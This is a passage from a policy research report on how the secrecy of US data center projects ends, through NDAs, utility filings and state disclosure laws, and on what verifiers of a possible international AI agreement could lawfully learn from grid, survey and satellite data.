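The planned power demand became public within days of the name. At a community meeting on July 31, Beale Infrastructure (2025) put the initial phase at 250 to 350 MW and the full project at 900 to 1,300 MW. Arizona Luminaria (2025) reported that Tucson Electric Power submitted its supply agreement to the state commission on August 25, with service to begin in May 2027. According to Beale Infrastructure, the agreement covers up to 286 MW. This is less than a third of the full plan, so the agreement alone greatly understated the site's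 possible size.

The Arizona Corporation Commission (2025) approved the contract on December 3 by a vote of 4–1. The customer was Humphrey's Peak Power LLC, so the contract would not have identified Amazon either.

Tucson's council had rejected the project by then, but Beale went ahead outside the city with a cooling system that needs much less water. Amazon then left the project, as Heinz confirmed in KGUN 9's *Amazon Web Services no longer attached to Project Blue*. He said he did not know who would replace it. The Arizona Daily Star, citing sources, reported that Beale was negotiating with Meta. Beale had never publicly confirmed Amazon's role. In Pima County's *Supervisors approve billion-dollar development deal with data center provider*, a deputy county administrator said only that the operator "will be announced in the future".

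The public learned the end user's name after 28 months, but that name later became outdated even though the site stayed the same. A name disclosed on a date in the "end user named" column can therefore stop being correct, as the sale of most of Hyperion also suggests.

### Cases with only some of the dates

In northwestern Louisiana, a resident asked her mayor and several state legislators about a rumored data center and got no answer. All of them had signed NDAs, according to Type Investigations (2026). On February 23, 2026, Governor Jeff Landry announced that Amazon would build a $12 billion group of campuses in Shreveport and Bossier Parish. The announcement made the project's purpose and the company's name public at the same time, on a date the state and Amazon could choose. How long the secrecy lasted is unknown because there is no firm date for the earliest NDA.

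Applied Digital's project in Harwood, North Dakota, was secret for a much shorter time than its project in Boyce, Louisiana. A company executive told legislators that it typically kept an NDA in place for about six weeks while it worked out whether the project was viable, then lifted it when it entered the permitting process (Beach, 2026, *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed*). In Boyce, 17 months passed between the first NDAs and the announcement. The first figure is the length of an NDA and the second is the whole period of secrecy, but they suggest that a developer can sometimes need far less than a year of secrecy.

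Even with a short NDA, residents got little notice. Senator Tim Mathern said people around Harwood learned of the project only six weeks before the company planned to break ground.

Residents may have had even less warning in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centers. Noël writes in *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, a paper for the campaign group Public Citizen, that officials were under NDAs and that residents learned of the project weeks before it began operating. Noël gives no dates, and Public Citizen wants to ban such agreements, so this is weaker evidence than the Tucson documents. If Noël is right, nearly all of the planning and construction took place before residents knew.

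### What made the information public

| How it came out | What the public learned | Before or after construction began |
|---|---|---|
| A public seller's deadline | Meta's name in Rosemount | Before |
| Records request | The purpose of the Hermantown project | Before |
| Utility records | 2.2 GW in Mason County | Before |
| Mistaken release or leak | Amazon's name in Tucson | Before |
| Company tracing | Meta's name in Piqua | Unclear |
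| Power plant permit | Meta's ownership of Sidecat LLC in Ohio | Unclear |
| A judge's objections | 220 MW in Beaver Dam | Three months after |
| Planned announcement | Applied Digital's project in Boyce | Shortly before |
| Planned announcement | That Utah's first large customer is a data center | After the grid connection was complete |

Most of these disclosures came before construction. A developer first needs land, zoning and power, and seeking each creates documents and gives neighbors a reason to ask questions. Journalists and campaigners also watch this stage most closely, so the pattern may partly reflect where they look.

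In none of the accounts of these projects did a satellite image end the secrecy. Satellite images cannot show a land option or a zoning application, and the developer has usually been through several public votes by the time the ground is cleared. Images might have helped more in Utah, where the lines and equipment for the site existed before the first public filing, but they would not have shown who the customer was.

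The most useful disclosures for monitoring many projects are those that a law requires by a certain date, because a verifier knows in advance when to look for them, which isn't possible when tracing companies. The University of Minnesota had to publish its regents' papers, and Minnesota Power had to file its contract with Google within 30 days of signing.

Only the people planning an announcement know in advance when it will come. In Boyce, it came too late for residents to influence the board's vote. Spotlight PA (2026) quotes a critic in Pennsylvania who argues that NDAs are meant to let a project gain so much momentum in private that it is "essentially too late to stop it" once people find out.

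Some projects, but not all, failed after residents opposed them. In Anthony Township, Pennsylvania, residents strongly opposed a data center planned by Talen, and county officials repeatedly voted against rezoning the land. Project Cumulus in Missouri also failed after residents organized. The projects in Rosemount and Hermantown won approval.

### Why an average would be misleading

A comparison like this leaves out projects that are still secret. Suppose developers start ten projects, of which five become public after one year and five stay secret for at least three. A researcher who looked after two years would find only the first five and calculate an average delay of one year. That average would be at least a year too low because the sample leaves out the projects that stayed secret longest.

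Examples from Utah and Texas suggest that some projects are missing. Utah's regulators know who one large customer is, but the public still does not. In Texas, very few developers had let ERCOT publish their details by early December 2026. News reports may have identified some of the other projects, so ERCOT's count does not show how many remain hidden. Some Texas officials also lack information. The Texas Tribune reports that a developer sued Hood County for rejecting a concept plan that did not say where the water would come from.

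Projects that developers abandon early may never become public. If a company considers five towns and chooses one, officials in the other four may have signed NDAs about a data center that was never built there. Nobody has much reason to investigate those agreements later.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Reporters are more likely to investigate a project when officials refuse to answer questions, so secrets that last a long time get more attention than short ones. It is hard to know which bias is larger.

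The recorded delays are not comparable either. Hyperion's is counted from the registration of a shell company, Hermantown's from an official's email, and Saline Township's from a formal utility filing, which normally comes much later in a project. Several delays have not ended, including the one for Utah's customer. Leaving it out would lower the average, but including it would mean guessing its final length. Four of the ten projects are Meta's, so the average would reflect that company's habits as much as the industry's.

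Statisticians can account for delays that have not ended yet, as medical researchers do when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. But those researchers know how many patients entered the trial, while nobody outside the companies and utilities has an equivalent list of data center projects.

The dates still show how long secrecy can last. In five of the ten projects, the public did not learn that the project was a data center for at least a year. In Rosemount and Tucson, it took 27 months, about as long as some data centers take to plan and build.

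### State laws against NDAs

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states introduced bills against data center NDAs, but only Delaware's had passed its legislature by August 21, 2026, according to Amy Miller's *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (2026). Business groups opposed many of the bills. Ohio's bill, which followed the dispute in Mount Orab, had not passed. Neither had a Wisconsin bill that would keep protections for trade secrets, as described in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026).

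Delaware's House approved its bill 37–3 on June 24, according to LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026). The governor has signed it, according to *Legislative Advocacy* (2026), a list of Delaware bills updated in September. The law stops state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing NDAs that would keep information about a data center of at least 100 MW from the public. It applies to any site capable of using that much power, according to the official summary, Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026), so a developer could not avoid the law by using less at first.

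The law would not have helped people identify J5, Laidley or Beignet, even though all three are Delaware companies. It restricts only what Delaware's governments can promise about data centers in Delaware.

An NDA ban also does not require disclosure. Officials can still keep quiet, and a records law like Kentucky's may let them refuse requests for documents.

New Jersey's bill is broader. The state Senate passed it in late October 2026, but it was not yet law. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026), based on a press release from the Senate Democrats, reports that the bill also covers agreements with people who sell land for data centers. Applicants would have to attest that they had made no such agreement. A town could not approve a project that broke the rule, so an NDA like the one the visitors offered Timothy Grosser on his Kentucky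 farm could keep a New Jersey developer from getting its permits.

North Dakota legislators considered a similar penalty before a special session in September 2026. Under their bill, a developer could lose its permit if an agency had signed an NDA with it. Governor Kelly Armstrong said that records law already prevents such agreements, and objected to punishing a company because an official broke the law. A technology industry representative warned that the state could stop a finished plan "over a paperwork violation". Supporters answered that breaking the existing law has little consequence, so a new rule needs a meaningful penalty.

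The fairness objection would be stronger if officials had asked for these agreements. In Rosemount, Meta's representative supplied the draft, and in Boyce, the board's director said Applied Digital required the NDAs. A company that writes a banned contract is at least partly responsible for it. Noël proposes fining the officials who sign. Fines would avoid canceling a project that a town wants, but they might not deter a company with billions of dollars at stake.

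Most of these bills would do little about secrecy in grid requests, because they apply to governments rather than privately owned utilities. Mathern proposed exempting public bodies that supply energy, so that they could negotiate with large customers as privately as other utilities do. Utah's failed bill covered sites of 20 MW or more, according to the Better Utah Institute, and dealt with agreements signed by state agencies and local governments. It would probably not have revealed the customer in docket 26-035-05, whose name is hidden from the public under confidentiality rules in that utility case.

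The Maryland General Assembly's *Economic Development Activity* was an exception. The bill would have banned NDAs and treated "public service companies" as part of the state under its public records law. People could then have requested records directly from a utility, though trade secret exemptions might still have applied. The bill had a committee hearing in March but had not passed the legislature by the time of Miller's count.

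Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro banned data center NDAs in August 2026, but only for agencies he oversees, Michigan Public reports. Townships, which often decide on zoning, could still sign them. A state Senate committee has since approved a bill that would cover local governments too, according to *Pa. Senate committee advances bill to prohibit NDAs in data center development*.

### Pima County's 90 days

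Some local governments have set their own limits on NDAs. After the dispute over Project Blue, Pima County's supervisors decided that NDAs must end 90 days before any county body votes on a project. All the details, including who the end user is, must then be made public, Heinz told the Arizona Daily Star.

Applied to Project Blue, the rule would have made Amazon's name public by March 19, 2025, about four months earlier than the memo did. Residents would have had three months to respond before the supervisors voted, instead of learning the name five weeks after the vote. But the project would still have been secret for just over two years. The rule is designed to inform people before a vote and does that well, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to know about a project when the developer first asks for power.

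It also assumes that there is an end user to name, although some developers have not yet found one. AI Now Institute's *Transparency*, a policy guide from a research group critical of the industry, acknowledges this problem and suggests that cities reject applications that cannot account for the site's use of resources. The guide also cites Big Rapids Township, Michigan, which bars its employees and elected officials from signing NDAs on matters of public interest. In its other local example, commissioners in Mooresville, North Carolina, needed no new law to refuse support for a $30 billion project without knowing which company was behind it.

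### What the companies have promised

Google has joined Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI in promising to end or phase out NDAs with local governments, according to WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026). Neither that report nor Saxena's list of pledges includes Meta, which was behind the secret projects in Rosemount, Piqua and Beaver Dam.

The timing of these promises suggests that public pressure mattered. Amazon made its promise on October 2, along with a $1 billion program for communities near its data centers (WSOC-TV, *Amazon ends data center NDAs with government agencies*, 2026). Saxena notes that Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee had questioned the practice days earlier. OpenAI followed in the week of the midterm elections. No law holds the companies to these promises, so they could drop them just as easily when the pressure falls.

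The pledges may also leave older confidentiality agreements in force. Novaknown reports that Amazon had not said whether it would release governments from NDAs they had already signed. Some of those agreements have years left to run.

Records can still be redacted after NDAs end. WSB-TV obtained a Google agreement with a water authority in Douglas County, Georgia, with many pages blacked out, and a development agreement with the same authority that hid even the company's name. Because the promises to end NDAs concern governments, a developer can still ask a privately owned utility to keep its grid request confidential.

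## What an outside verifier could lawfully obtain

A utility could still keep its file on a new customer confidential even if every company stopped signing NDAs with local governments. Suppose that in January 2027 a Delaware company asks a privately owned utility in the Midwest for 300 MW at a rural site, with service to begin in January 2030. A developer owns the company, and an AI firm has agreed to rent the whole data center. The developer holds an option on the land, county officials know the project only by a code name, and the site needs a new substation.

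The table gives estimates of what five kinds of verifier could lawfully learn about this request, based on how similar projects became public. Delays run from the date of the request.

| | Member of the public | Intervenor under an NDA | State or federal official | Foreign government | Inspector under an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal route | Records requests, planning papers, company registers | Evidence in a commission case | The utility's records; a subpoena | Public papers, satellite images, a diplomatic request | A national law that puts the agreement into effect |
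| Likely delay | A few months to more than two years | 7 to 18 months | Weeks, if the official knows to ask | As long as for the public, or until construction | Whatever deadline the law sets |
| Site | Usually | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Megawatts | Sometimes, often as a range | Usually | Yes | Sometimes, or a rough estimate from images | Yes |
| Start date | Roughly | Usually | Yes | Roughly | Yes |
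| End user | Sometimes | Sometimes | If the utility knows, or by subpoena | Sometimes | Yes, if someone must declare it |
| Beneficial owner | Sometimes, by tracing | Sometimes | By subpoena | Sometimes, by tracing | Yes, if someone must declare it |
| Use of the computers | In general terms | In general terms | In general terms | In general terms | Only with access to the chips |

### Verifiers without official powers

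If the project followed Hermantown's timetable, residents would learn in about January 2028 that it was a data center, and in July 2028 who was behind it. They would know its size only as a wide range. If it resembled the project in Utah's docket 26-035-05, the grid connection would be complete before residents heard anything. The public has a better chance of finding out early than Utah's residents had, because the new substation may appear in grid planning papers.

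An intervenor can't obtain any information until there is a case to join. At Hyperion, Beaver Dam and Hermantown, the utility filed its application 7 to 18 months after the first documented step in the project. The same delay here would put the filing between August 2027 and July 2028. Commissions usually admit only parties with a stake in the outcome, such as other customers, so a researcher who wants to know where AI chips are going might not qualify. Michigan's commission approved the Saline Township contracts without any intervenors, and Utah's allowed only regulators to see some terms.

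The NDA also normally limits use of the information to the case, so an intervenor could know the site, the megawatts and the customer's name but be unable to tell an inspector any of them. A journalist who knows only half of these facts but is not bound by an NDA may be more useful for verification.

### What officials can demand

A state utility commission can generally examine a utility's records at any time, so it could in principle see the 300 MW request within weeks, without waiting for a contract. But its staff have to know to ask for it. Ohio's regulators told local newspapers that they were unaware of any power request for Mount Orab, although the utility would have received one.

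The utility's file may also lack the two names a verifier most wants. Entergy's executive learned the terms of Meta's deal with Blue Owl from the news. To get further information, officials would need a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testimony, which can apply to people the commission does not regulate. A subpoena to the firm that formed the Delaware company, or to the company's bank, would probably reveal the owner. The Treasury no longer collects owners' names from US companies, so federal officials can no longer expect to look the owner up there.

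An official can issue a subpoena only for a matter within the office's authority, and curiosity about AI computing is not enough. Officials may also decide not to use the powers they have. In Louisiana, a judge ordered Meta to hand over data on its power needs, but the elected commissioners reversed the order. Texas avoided the need for subpoenas by requiring developers to answer its audit as a condition of connecting to the grid. This is probably the fastest way to question hundreds of developers at once.

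Members of Congress often have to rely on persuasion to obtain information. In a 2025 letter, House members accepted that some confidentiality is necessary but complained that data centers' expected demand and payment terms are often redacted, which makes it hard even for policymakers to assess the deals (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, *Letter on Data Centers and Rising Energy Bills*).

On March 31, 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut wrote to utility regulators in all 50 states, according to his office's *Blumenthal Investigates Big Tech’s Use of Non-Disclosure Agreements*. The letters came from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), where he is the senior minority member, and only he signed them. They were requests, so regulators could decline to answer. A subpoena would have needed support from the majority.

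Blumenthal asked regulators whether anyone proposing or running a data center had sought to restrict information about its energy or water use. If so, he requested the number of such requests, the names of those who made them and copies of the agreements by April 20. He also asked regulators to commit to releasing any NDAs. He did not ask for a list of pending grid requests, but the names alone could be useful, because a shell company that asks a state's utility commission for secrecy probably has a project in that state.

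Few of the replies seem to be public. Broadband Breakfast's *North Dakota Regulators Can’t Help Blumenthal on Data Center Oversight* (2026) reports that North Dakota's commission planned a limited response. Its chair, Randy Christmann, said, "They don't come to us. We don't regulate them." He was wary of setting a precedent for answering all 535 members of Congress. The commission would not promise to release NDAs and said it would follow the state's confidentiality laws.

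Yet the same commission had just approved early construction work on a $110 million power project for a data center near Fargo. The case file listed a new substation, a 1.74-mile line, the operator's name (Applied Digital) and a peak demand of up to 280 MW. That is nearly everything a verifier would want to know about the hypothetical request, so Blumenthal might have learned more by asking about power lines than about NDAs.

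### Federal surveys of data centers

In March 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, launched voluntary pilot surveys of data center companies in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area (EIA, 2026). It asked each of the 196 companies it identified to report on at least one data center's energy sources, electricity consumption, site, servers and cooling.

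EIA's administrator told senators in an April letter that the pilots were a step toward "a nationwide mandatory survey" and also included questions about on-site generation. The Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that the pilots covered only a fraction of US data centers.

EIA proposed the national survey on November 27. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover every data center designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment, and that EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year. The notice doesn't list the questions or say whether companies would have to answer. In 2024, EIA used emergency powers for a similar survey of cryptocurrency mines, but stopped after two mining companies sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive, as Kearney reported for Reuters. The new survey is going through the ordinary public comment process,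 which should make it harder to attack as rushed.

EIA would publish only aggregate figures, under the federal Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA). When an agency collects survey answers under the law's confidentiality pledge (see EIA's *CIPSEA Confidentiality Pledge Revision Notice*, 2017), it may use them only for statistics, not for regulation or law enforcement. The US government could therefore have the best list of data centers in the country but be unable to use it to check compliance with an AI agreement, unless Congress changed the law or EIA collected the data on different terms.

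EIA has proposed paperwork for giving people secure access to confidential microdata (individual survey answers) for "evidence building". A researcher might be able to use this access to study how much power large sites draw, but could not publish anything that identified a site.

The survey would also come too late to give early warning. Each year's survey would cover the previous year, so a data center that opened in January 2030 would first report a full year's consumption in 2031, four years after the grid request.

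A new law may produce more revealing figures. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). When the Senate passed the bill, Edwards (2026) explained in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* that it would require utilities to separately report the electricity they sell to data centers.

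商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of an article on the legal news site JD Supra, reports that the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) must add electricity sales to data centers to Form 861. EIA already publishes each utility's answers to that form under the utility's name. If it publishes the new figures the same way, the entry for a rural utility with one data center would in effect disclose that site's annual consumption. A 300 MW site running at 80% of its capacity would use about 2.1 million megawatt-hours a year.

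According to the same Taiwanese summary, FERC has approved a proposal for utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a register of large loads. This account is second-hand, and it is unclear who could read the register. If it is right, federal officials might soon be able to look up a utility's large customers, though not necessarily those customers' tenants.

### The European Union's reporting scheme

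The European Union already collects site-level figures. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive applies to data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment, half of EIA's proposed threshold. A 2024 regulation requires operators to send annual reports to a European database. Each report must include the data center's name, owner, operator, local area, start date, installed computing power, energy consumption and water use.

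Most of these figures are not public for individual sites. The European Commission publishes totals for each country and the whole EU, and the regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep each site's figures confidential. The directive requires operators to publish much of the same information themselves, but they may leave out information protected by trade-secret or confidentiality law. So whether an outsider can look up a particular site depends on what its operator publishes, or on any stricter national rule.

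The European scheme would give an inspector a better starting point than anything in the US, because governments already hold a file on each large site. But it covers only data centers that are already running, so it would not show the 300 MW request in 2027. It also exempts sites that serve only defense or civil protection, an exception that an AI agreement could hardly allow. Finally, an operator who rents out space may not decide what the computers do.

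### What a foreign government or an inspector could get

A foreign government has few rights to American records. Some states do not have to answer requests even from Americans who live in other states. Virginia, for example, gives access only to its own citizens and some news organizations, and the US Supreme Court upheld that limit in 2013. Treaties on legal assistance between countries are mainly for criminal investigations, so they would not normally apply to the building of a data center. FERC could choose to share grid data with a foreign government but does not have to.

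An outside verifier could use satellites without permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of ways to find AI chips that a country has not declared, reports that satellite surveillance reliably detects data centers above about 10 MW, mainly by their cooling equipment. This figure comes from a single open-source analysis. A site 30 times as large would be very hard to miss once construction was well advanced, probably in 2028 or 2029. Electricity records could reveal it a year or more earlier and help explain its purpose.

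An inspector's powers would depend on an agreement that does not exist yet. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and find that five include monitoring power consumption. The usual idea is to search utility records for demand that is high and nearly constant day and night. This requires the utility's cooperation, so it would be least reliable in a country trying to hide something.

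One of the five is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress toward AI much smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the US and China locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. Its methods include power monitoring, mandatory reporting, supply chain tracking, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Intelligence and police agencies in each member country would do much of the searching, so an American agency would probably read the utility's file before any foreign inspector did.

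The draft bans concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Sixteen of them draw roughly 16 kW, about as much as a dozen American homes. FERC's suggested threshold for a large load is some 3,000 times higher, so the ban covers clusters much too small to appear in any large-load queue. Grid requests could help inspectors find the biggest sites, but not enforce the limit.

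### Whether electricity data is easy to share

Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information. Electricity data is less sensitive than a chip's contents or a model's code, though not necessarily easier to share. Knowing that a site uses 300 MW would not help anyone copy an AI model.

The second half is doubtful because Alabama Power and Wisconsin's commission both withheld data centers' megawatt figures, and by early December very few Texas developers had let ERCOT publish theirs. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether each method is technically possible, but they warn that legal and commercial barriers may cause problems sooner than technical ones. Such barriers have already limited access to electricity data.

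But these disputes were mostly about making information public. The Texas developers had to give the state their answers, and Wisconsin's utilities gave their commission the full figures. Disclosing information to a government in confidence is much easier than publishing it, and an inspector would need only the confidential disclosure.

The companies' best argument for secrecy concerns prices, which a verifier does not need. The verifier mainly needs the site, the megawatts, the dates and the end user. An agreement limited to those four items would avoid most of the serious commercial objections.

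Disclosure to inspectors would still raise some objections. An inspector from a country with its own AI companies might pass a rival's construction schedule to them. The security objection is also stronger for a foreign power than for a local newspaper, at least when the information includes detailed grid models. Inspectors could probably do without those models. They would still have to handle the list of sites carefully, although a foreign power with good satellites could find most of the large ones anyway.

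If Congress passed a law to implement a treaty, that law could override state trade-secret and customer-confidentiality rules. Many private contracts would need no change. For example, Google's contract with Minnesota Power already allows disclosures required by law, as did Amazon's NDA with Pima County.

The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent. It requires chemical companies to report certain activities and admit international inspectors, protects the business information they provide from public records requests, and lets officials seek a search warrant if a company refuses entry. American companies accepted those terms for a weapon that almost nobody wanted them to make. AI companies would have much more to lose, so they would probably fight a similar law harder in Congress. If it passed, a utility could not refuse an inspector just because a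 customer wanted privacy.

### What a complete grid file would miss

An inspector who obtained everything the utility has on the 300 MW site could still only roughly estimate its computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate, in round numbers, that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW, so the site could run about 300,000 of them. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kW, or almost 13 MW for 10,000 chips before cooling. At that rate, 300 MW would power at most about 235,000. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a site that opened in 2030 could have the computing power of many more H100s than either estimate suggests.

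Neither estimate shows what the chips are used for. Cloud storage, web search, cryptocurrency mining and AI all use a lot of power around the clock, as do aluminum smelters and paper mills. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an EIA count of 137 US cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW. A building permit may show that a site is not a smelter, but it will not show whether the site trains new AI models or answers questions with existing ones.

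A prohibited training run could also be too short to show up in billing data. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, where a FLOP is one step of arithmetic. An H100 can perform about 10^15 of these per second. If the chips achieve 40% of that speed, the time needed on 10,000 of them is:

10^24 ÷ (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds, or about three days

With 300,000 chips working together at the same efficiency, the run would take less than two and a half hours. A monthly bill or an annual survey would average that run with everything else the site did. Second-by-second measurements could provide a clue that training was under way, because training often makes thousands of chips speed up and pause together. But an operator could use batteries to smooth the resulting swings in power use. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors will at first need ongoing physical access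 to the chips.

Some developers may never file a grid request. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a company could hide its electricity use from utilities at any scale by generating its own power. But even an off-grid power plant can leave public records, such as the permit for Meta's Sidecat site in Ohio. A developer who avoids the utility will usually have to deal with an environmental regulator and a gas supplier, so an inspector should also have access to the regulator's and supplier's records.

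An AI data center is harder to spot if it uses an existing grid connection. If the owner of a 300 MW cryptocurrency mine replaced the machines with AI servers, the site might not need new power lines or a new grid request. The same is true when one tenant replaces another. A developer could also spread the chips across 31 sites of slightly less than 10 MW each, where satellite detection is less reliable and each site looks like an ordinary industrial customer to its utility. Splitting up a cluster makes training slower and more complicated, but methods that need less communication between sites are reducing these drawbacks.

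Sales records could fill some of these gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch's catalog of data centers, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15% of all the chips. Sales records often show who owns chips but not where they are, so they would complement grid requests, which often give a site's location but hide its owner. If a company had bought 300,000 H100-equivalents and declared sites for only 200,000, an inspector with both sets of records could look for roughly 100 MW of unexplained demand.
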